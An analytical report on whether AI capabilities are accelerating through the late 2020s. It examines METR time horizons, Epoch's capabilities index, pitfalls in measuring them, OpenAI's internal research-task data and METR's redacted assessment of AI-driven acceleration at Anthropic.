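# Whether AI progress will keep accelerating through the late 2020s, and how much pressure it will bring

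## What the claim says and how to make it testable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or mathematics. The strongest systems today are large neural networks, which acquire their abilities by training on vast amounts of data. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These systems have improved quickly since the early 2020s. One forecast is that they will improve at an increasing rate until about 2030, without a single sudden leap, and that laboratories and society will have less and less time to respond before AI transforms the economy.

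This forecast consists of four statements, and any one of them can be false while the rest are true. People tend to accept or reject all four together.

### The four parts

The mildest part of the claim is that progress is fast. Speed is usually measured by doubling time, the period in which some measure of ability doubles. A doubling time of six months is fast even if it never changes. A testable version of this part is that the best available model's result on a named measure will double at least once a year through 2029.

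Acceleration, for this forecast, means a rise in the rate of progress, so that doublings come closer together. AI progress would accelerate if, for instance, the average doubling time in 2028 and 2029 were shorter than in 2025 and 2026. Steady exponential growth (1, 2, 4, 8) does not count as acceleration in this sense, although it adds more each year in absolute terms. Even a slow technology can accelerate, for example if its doubling time falls from thirty years to twenty.

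Progress is continuous if each new level of ability follows a slightly lower one. A discontinuity is a single step that delivers many years of progress at the previous rate. A judge should decide in advance how many years count as "many"; three would be a reasonable threshold. Continuous progress can still be very fast. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours but the slope is steep. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disputed whether AI progress will be continuous in this sense.

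Whether pressure grows depends on both how fast AI advances and how fast the people who must respond can act. If AI's pace doubles while a law still takes two years to pass, pressure rises, but it may not if lawmakers or safety researchers also double their pace, perhaps with AI's help. Evidence about AI alone therefore cannot settle this part of the claim.

Splitting the forecast also helps prevent overconfidence. Someone who gives each of the four parts an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole forecast only 41%. The parts are not independent, since acceleration makes pressure more likely, so the figure would be higher, but it cannot exceed the probability of the least likely part.

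### The terms behind the forecast

Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores cannot pass 100%, and they tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle, and then levelling off near the top. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who now works at the research organisation METR, said in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, that models saturate the current benchmarks, researchers write harder ones, and models then saturate those too. A steep rise in the middle of the curve or a levelling off near the ceiling therefore doesn't show that AI progress has sped up or slowed down.

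METR measures AI abilities by time horizon, a metric with no upper limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that the figure is not how long an AI can work on its own, and that it varies between kinds of work. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

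Much of the improvement in AI models comes from two inputs, training compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which was roughly 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), another author's revision of a forecasting model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023, uses growth rates from the research institute Epoch AI. At those rates, training compute grows four- to fivefold each year and algorithms become about three times more efficient, so effective compute grows roughly twelvefold. The post concedes that algorithmic progress may not act as a simple multiplier on compute.

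The endpoint of AI progress also needs a definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The entry *Transformative AI* on the forum LessWrong notes that this definition is unusual because it rests on effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence refer to levels of ability. The term is still imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution".

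Terms for abilities, such as AGI, also shift in meaning in conversation. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel of about ten people whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she pressed some of them on how these answers fit together, they fell back on a much milder idea of AGI.

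Takeoff is the transition from AI with substantial economic effects to AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, and beyond. Davidson's model measures it from when AI could automate 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could automate all of them. *Takeoff speeds update* explains that a task counts as automatable once it would be profitable to automate and organisations could make the necessary adjustments within a year if they gave it priority, even if they have not done so.

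The difference between capability and economic impact explains much of the disagreement. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said informed views on AI's peak effect range from 0.3 extra percentage points of economic growth to growth of 1,000% a year or more. In Cotra's account, the slower camp reasons from the past 150 years, when growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year despite the arrival of electricity, television and computers. Someone can hold that view and still expect benchmark results to climb steeply, so it is hard to infer capability from GDP figures or GDP from benchmark results.

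### Two meanings of "crunch time"

Writers on AI progress often use "crunch time" to mean the period of greatest pressure, when AI advances so fast that time to respond becomes the main constraint. They give very different dates for it.

Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the period between the full or nearly full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI too powerful for people to control. Her default guess is that it will last about twelve months, and Wiblin's summary of the interview puts it at "perhaps a year or less". *Takeoff speeds update* starts crunch time much earlier, at society's "wake-up", when AI can automate a small but significant share of economic tasks, and ends it when AI can automate the whole economy. That period lasts two to three years with the post's revised numbers and four with Davidson's original ones.

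The short and long estimates describe different periods. In the takeoff model, AI research becomes fully automatable slightly before the rest of the economy does, so Cotra's window opens around when the other one closes. A claim in late 2026 that crunch time has begun could therefore be true in the wide sense but false in Cotra's. The evidence for each also differs. Wake-up should show in investment and public debate, while the automation of research happens inside companies that may prefer not to disclose it.

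Even *Takeoff speeds update* uses "crunch time" inconsistently, since its conclusion ties the term to the automation of AI research rather than of economic tasks. *Slowing AI* uses it more loosely, placing crunch time "shortly before critical models are deployed". Any forecast that uses the term needs to specify which events mark the start and end of crunch time.

### Three invented series

An example with made-up numbers shows why acceleration and continuity are hard to judge while they happen. Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of one hour at month 0 and the first doubling takes six months, close to METR's long-run figure of six to seven months.

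In the steady series, the horizon doubles every six months. In the accelerating series, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (6 months, then 5.4, then 4.86). The leap series follows the steady one until month 24, when a single new model multiplies the horizon by 256, equivalent to eight doublings, or four years of the earlier trend. The six-month doublings then resume.

| Month | Steady (hours) | Accelerating (hours) | Leap (hours) |
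|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 18 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 24 | 16 | 29 | 16, then 4,096 |
| 30 | 32 | 96 | 8,192 |
| 36 | 64 | 415 | 16,384 |
| 48 | 256 | about 39,700 | 65,536 |
| 60 | 1,024 | no finite value | 262,144 |

On an ordinary chart, all three series appear to shoot straight up at the right-hand edge. A logarithmic chart, on which each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, shows how they differ. The steady series is a straight line. The leap series is two parallel straight lines with a vertical step between them. The accelerating series bends upwards. Its first n doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is always less than 60, so the curve becomes vertical at month 60 and the horizon goes to infinity.

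An AI that matched skilled humans on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, and METR calls this a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially. Horizons could therefore accelerate even while some underlying ability improved at a constant pace, so other measures would be needed to confirm that the acceleration extends beyond time horizons.

How long the steady and accelerating series stay indistinguishable depends on METR's error bars. These have historically spanned about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model of late 2025, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With a factor of two, the accelerating series leaves the error band around the steady one after about 25 months, and the two bands stop overlapping after about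 32. By month 32, the accelerating horizon has reached about 170 hours, or about a working month, its doubling time has fallen below three months, and the series is more than halfway to the point where its curve goes vertical.

Fitting a curve through many models is more reliable than comparing single points because random errors partly cancel, but errors that grow with task length remain. Most of METR's longer tasks lack timed human attempts, so consistently misjudging their length could create or hide a bend in the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which by itself flattens the end of the curve.

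The leap is the reverse case. It is obvious at month 24, but nothing in the earlier data signals it. Even so, sparse measurement can make a leap hard to tell from acceleration. At month 48 the accelerating and leap series are within a factor of two of each other, so the end points alone don't show which pattern occurred. Between months 48 and 54 the accelerating series grows about 95-fold, so a judge who saw only two models half a year apart might well report a leap where there was none.

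For those who must respond to AI progress, whether it accelerates matters more than how fast it starts. If a two-year response begins at month 24, horizons at its end are 16 times longer than at its start in the steady series, and nearly 1,400 times longer in the accelerating one.

Real data pose the same problem. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four curve shapes to METR's results, and all four matched the past about equally well. Their forecasts differed. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032, while an upward-bending curve reached them in November 2027 and December 2029. A curve that levels off almost never reached even one month. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 favour a straight line or a slight upward bend. But when the author refitted the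 curves to the longer record, the fits still barely differed.

Forecasters have still had to choose a shape for the curve. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the basis of a widely read scenario, gave substantial weight to one on which each doubling takes 10% less time, as in the accelerating series above. Such a curve becomes infinite at a finite date, which METR's own measure does not yet support very well, according to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* *AGI both does and doesn’t have an infinite time horizon* reports that in a later model from the same group, changing one setting from doublings that get slightly easier to doublings of constant difficulty moves the predicted date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

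### The questions, in order

The order matters because each answer limits the next. There is no point in asking what caused a speed-up before establishing that one occurred.

1. On which measures has the rate of progress risen, and by more than noise and choices of analysis can explain?
2. If it has risen, how much of the rise comes from AI's own help with AI research, and how much from money, chips and new training methods?
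3. Can that help sustain itself, or does each further improvement become too hard to find?
4. Can compute, investment and electricity supply keep growing until 2030?
5. Does the record show a smooth rise, and what would make a sudden jump likely?
6. How much time will AI laboratories have to test and secure each new generation of models?
7. How much time will governments, firms and workers have, given how fast AI actually spreads?
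8. What probability does each of the four parts deserve by 2030, and which observations should change it?

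## Measuring whether progress is accelerating

Two public series go back far enough to show whether AI's rate of progress has changed. One is METR's time horizon, which starts with GPT-2, from 2019. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Both steepened in 2024. Publicly released models have since kept to the faster pace, with at most a slight further acceleration by November 2026.

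### How METR builds a time horizon

No single benchmark is both easy enough to measure GPT-2 and hard enough to measure a current model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, therefore combines three sets of tasks: 66 new short tasks, a set of longer software tasks called HCAST, and a set of AI research problems called RE-Bench. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from Second Thoughts, explains that the short tasks represent single steps in a developer's work and take between 1 and 30 seconds. RE-Bench problems can take an expert eight hours.

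METR then times people with relevant expertise on the tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the longest tasks, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies. It took experts 23 hours 37 minutes on average.

AI models attempt the same tasks, and software scores each attempt. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes. The curve can be written as

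p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is its 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls with length. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 4^(−1/k). Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. Those two points imply a k of about 0.53, which would put the model's 90% horizon at about 13 minutes.

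When the curve is this flat, a small error in the measured success rate produces a large error in the estimated horizon. If METR's tasks happened to suit the model, so that it succeeded 60% of the time at a length where its true rate was 50%, its estimated horizon would more than double.

Finally, METR takes the models that set a record on release, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

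### METR's doubling times

In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over 2019–2025, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Horizons grow between three- and fourfold a year at the 196-day rate and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same update, puts the recent pace at one doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year.

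Part of this speed-up came from the change of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. On the new suite, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

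The evidence for acceleration is also stronger on the new task suite than on the old one. On the old suite, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days over the whole period and 129 to 211 days since 2023, so the two overlap widely. On the new suite, the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the old suite's whole-period interval. METR's data favour a speed-up, but its size depends on which tasks METR includes.

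The modelling mistake that METR fixed in March 2026 affects the trend less. The fix lowered recent horizons by at most 20%, or about a third of a doubling. At the 89-day pace, horizons doubled seven or eight times during 2024 and 2025, so losing a third of one doubling would lengthen the doubling time by only a few days.

METR's newest estimate dates from 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, compared with 89 days in January. The two suites differ, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that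 the doubling time is getting shorter.

The work-week figure also gives a rough check of which January trend has held. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the January suite. GPT-6 Astra came out about nine months later.

| Doubling time | Horizon it predicts for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | about 14 hours |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | about 24 hours |
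| 89 days (trend since 2024) | about 48 hours |

A work week is about 40 hours, which is close to the fastest trend and far above the slowest, so the speed-up of 2024 appears to have lasted. It is also more than at least one experienced forecaster expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and an 80th percentile of about 40. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

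### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The ECI uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a mathematics index of the same type. A model's chance of answering a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, of which Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo* counts more than 42.

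If a equals 1, a model of ability 1 scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and 27% on one of difficulty 2. Epoch knows only the scores, so it estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all of them. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so Epoch can put a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 on one scale even if they share hardly any tests.

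Epoch sets the size of an ECI point by convention, because the formula doesn't determine it. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

### The break of 2024 and what followed

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best available model improved on this scale by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024.

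A later analysis by Epoch AI dates the start of the new trend to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Since then the frontier has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

METR's series and the ECI agree fairly well on the size of the change. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, cites a rule of thumb from Epoch that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every seven or eight months at 8 points a year, and about every four months at 14 to 15 points a year. But the rule comes from comparing the two series, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

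Epoch tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, a mathematics index, and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It checked predictions because a flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly.

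Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best predicted the ECI, the horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. Only the curves imply further acceleration, so the choice between them and the straight lines matters for a forecast to 2030.

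WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change in the rate of progress. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. The acceleration could therefore be narrower than the headline figures suggest.

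METR's November update gives similar evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these show that models are weak at work that needs judgement, but without earlier results on the same tasks, we can't tell how fast they are improving.

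The ECI can also show whether progress in publicly released models sped up again after 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of 17 points in just under 13 months, or about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 to 15.

The difference is too small to count as acceleration, given the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI's o3, for example, has a 90% interval about three points wide. If Astra's is similar, the rate of improvement from GPT-5 to Astra is between 14 and 17 points a year, and the low end matches the old trend.

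Unreleased models may show a different trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that a single jump, with no other change in the rate of progress, could explain the results from public models alone, but he argues that Anthropic's internal series, the AECI, rules out that explanation.

### How the measurement goes wrong

The choice of start date can make progress appear to accelerate. On Epoch's figures, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 three months later. Progress up to GPT-5 averaged nearly 15 points a year if measured from o1-mini, but between 11 and 12 if measured from o1. With o1 as the starting point, progress seems to have sped up by more than a third after GPT-5, while with o1-mini there is almost no change. The fairest safeguard is to fix the start date before looking at the result, or to try several and report them all.

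More frequent releases can have a similar effect. If a company starts publishing every intermediate version, a chart with one point per release will have more points near its end, giving that period more weight in the fitted line. Epoch therefore repeated its analysis with one value per day instead of one per model, and its conclusions held.

Few of the tasks used to measure AI time horizons are long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less.

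To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few were left to set an upper limit on the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

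The problem grew with the next models. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* places Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of what METR could measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR's readings in June 2026 were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A forecaster could use the same model as evidence of a slowdown or of a leap, depending on which reading they chose.

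Saturated benchmarks cause a related difficulty for the ECI. In the formula above, one unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the range, but only from 95% to 98% near the top. A few faulty questions can hide a gain that small or make one appear where there was none. Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gives the example of SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs. The best score was about 2% in late 2023, and Mythos Preview reached 93.9%, so further improvement can barely show. Epoch adds harder benchmarks as older ones saturate, but the estimate for the newest models then depends on the few tests that still challenge them.

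A deeper problem is that ECI points may not represent equal amounts of improvement across the scale. Suppose three models released a year apart score 130, 145 and 160. Progress was steady only if the two 15-point gains represent equal improvement. If the second gain represents twice as much improvement as the first, progress accelerated but the scores don't show it. Stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a straight line of scores over time into an upward curve without changing the order of any models.

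Even setting the scale can introduce errors. Todd reports that Anthropic anchored its version of the index to a later edition of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original, which made its scores too high to compare directly with Epoch's.

METR measures tasks in hours of human work, a unit that has meaning outside the measurement. But on METR's chart, the step from one hour to two is the same size as the step from one month to two. Todd notes that many people expect the later steps to be easier, because an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of his post objected that a junior developer who handles multiweek tasks well can't necessarily run a large project for months or years. If the reader is right, doublings may not get easier, and one of the main arguments for an upward bend in the horizon curve fails.

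An acceleration is therefore more credible when it appears in several measures with different weaknesses. The 2024 change does so within programming and mathematics, but no later change in public models clearly does.

### Todd's check of early 2026

In early 2026, many people in Silicon Valley thought a second acceleration had begun. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview two months later. Todd examined the evidence and concluded it was too early to tell.

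On METR's measure, Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50% success and on it, or slightly below, at 80%. Mythos appeared to be ahead of the trend on agentic coding, in which a model does software work over many steps by itself. But this was a single data point, and Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. A company that uses several steps' worth of computing power at once gets the improvement early, but can't keep making such large jumps at the same rate.

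Todd also looked at revenue, which he considers the hardest benchmark to game. The combined revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

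Combined growth can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. If one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold each year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Benchmark records can also start to improve faster without any company speeding up, when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one and begins to set them.

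The price of renting AI chips had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. The increase is consistent with accelerating progress, since more useful AI makes chips more valuable, but Todd thought it might equally reflect a temporary surge in demand for coding tools.

He then named results that would help settle the question. One was whether Mythos would reach a time horizon of about six hours at 80% success, which would have amounted to six months of progress in two months. Naam reports that METR estimated about three hours. Another was whether the next one or two major models would also be above the ECI trend. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is one or two points above a line drawn from GPT-5 at 14 to 15 points a year. Neither result rules out a second acceleration, but both fell short of what a strong one would have produced.

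### The dispute over the 50% bar

Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects the measure METR built on them, because it rates an AI by the length of tasks it gets right only half the time. Few people would rely on an accountant or a surgeon with that record, and readers who see a chart labelled in hours may think the AI can dependably do work of that length.

METR's defenders can reply that the bar of 50% success is the same for every model, so it affects the level of the trend more than its slope. Witkin, a severe critic of METR's method, notes that models improve at a similar rate when METR sets the bar at 80%, although the tasks are much shorter. METR also has a statistical reason to use 50%, because a logistic curve is easiest to estimate near its middle, and a 99% horizon would depend heavily on a few failures on very short tasks.

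How reliable an AI must be also depends on the work. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* points out that high reliability matters most when users can't easily check the result or failure has serious consequences. Programmers can often run tests and undo a bad change, so a tool that succeeds half the time can still save them effort, but the same tool would be dangerous in a military operation.

The reply about slopes holds only while the 50% and 80% horizons rise together, and in early 2026 they seemed to diverge. Another commenter argued that since o3 the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier, slower slope, while the 50% horizon kept climbing. The gap may come from noise in the 50% estimates, as some METR staff suspected. If it is real, models are completing longer tasks some of the time, but they aren't becoming reliable on them any faster than before. Whether progress has accelerated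 would then depend on which success rate is used.

### OpenAI's research tasks

Records of work inside OpenAI illustrate that dependence. In September 2026 the company published its models' success rates on its researchers' own tasks, sorted by how long a person would need. Naam calculated that over the first seven months of the year, the models reached 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that July was no better than the average. He reads this as no growth at a time when benchmarks and forecasts pointed to rapid growth.

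OpenAI published newer data in November. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after adjusting in the models' favour for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Google's figure was about nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

The same update shows large gains on longer tasks. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, the success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

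Naam's flat line is compatible with these gains. Rough METR-style curves through the middle of the two time bands put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's models at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours by the autumn, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger here than against METR's older data.

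Naam also stresses the gap between OpenAI's 16 minutes and the horizons of several hours that benchmarks imply, which he puts at a factor of 33. The gap is good evidence that real research is harder than METR's tasks. Naam acknowledges that part of it arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. A constant gap, however wide, would not change the growth rate, so only a widening gap would count against acceleration. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening covers just a few months of 2026.

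OpenAI warns that researchers may have given its models different work as the models improved. If researchers began to delegate harder problems within each time band, the success rates understate progress. Results also vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of work could move the average even if no model improved.

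On its internal version of the ECI, OpenAI measured a gain of 16.4 points a year from August 2025, close to the public rate of about 16 and slightly faster than the trend of 14. Over roughly the same months, its models' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled, but the length of the tasks researchers could depend on them to do barely increased.

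## Finding out whether AI is causing the speed-up

A trend line can show that progress has sped up, but not why. The 2024 acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which were trained with a new method, at a time when AI tools did little to help experienced programmers. To attribute a later speed-up to AI, investigators have to show that progress got faster, that no other input explains it, and that AI helps researchers enough to account for it. AI companies hold most of the data needed for this, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of its own.

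### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports METR's investigation of whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. METR worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

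According to Zvi, who reproduces long passages of the assessment, Anthropic shared data including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of how efficient its training methods had become, headcount, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, whose agreed scope excluded the most sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a few items.

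The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes the company's unreleased models. Since October 2025 the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If it had previously risen 14 points a year, like the public ECI, it would now be rising about 27 points a year, with an interval of 21 to 39.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate to most of the METR staff who worked on the project, which suggests that some disagreed.

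According to Infobae, METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the speed-up, may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times. Also, the AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work.

Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

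### What METR ruled out, and what readers can't check

An AI company's progress can speed up because its training compute is growing faster than before. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that this doesn't explain the acceleration, though compute still contributed to progress in both periods.

Other possible causes remain, such as more researchers, better data, or new training methods like those behind the acceleration of 2024. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain.

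That 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old rate, the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and AI's part is about 0.7. Without AI's help, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. If the company is actually progressing at 1.3 times the old rate, AI adds only about 0.24.

Readers can't retrace how METR arrived at the 80%. The full report was about 100 pages long, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public version states that training compute was not the cause, but leaves out the evidence needed to verify this. Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's findings depend on the redacted material, and METR kept the right to disclose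 this and the fact that Anthropic had made redactions.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also decided which evidence about itself the public would see.

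The public therefore has to rely largely on METR's account. METR has little financial reason to exaggerate, because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they do give it access to their models and free use of them. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine it.

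### Why public models looked close to trend

Over roughly the same year, the best public models gained about 16 ECI points, only slightly more than the earlier trend of 14 to 15 a year. Both results can be correct because they cover different models.

Some of Anthropic's strongest models are not public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. They have a modest effect on the estimate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR says its own figure is higher because it added newer unreleased models.

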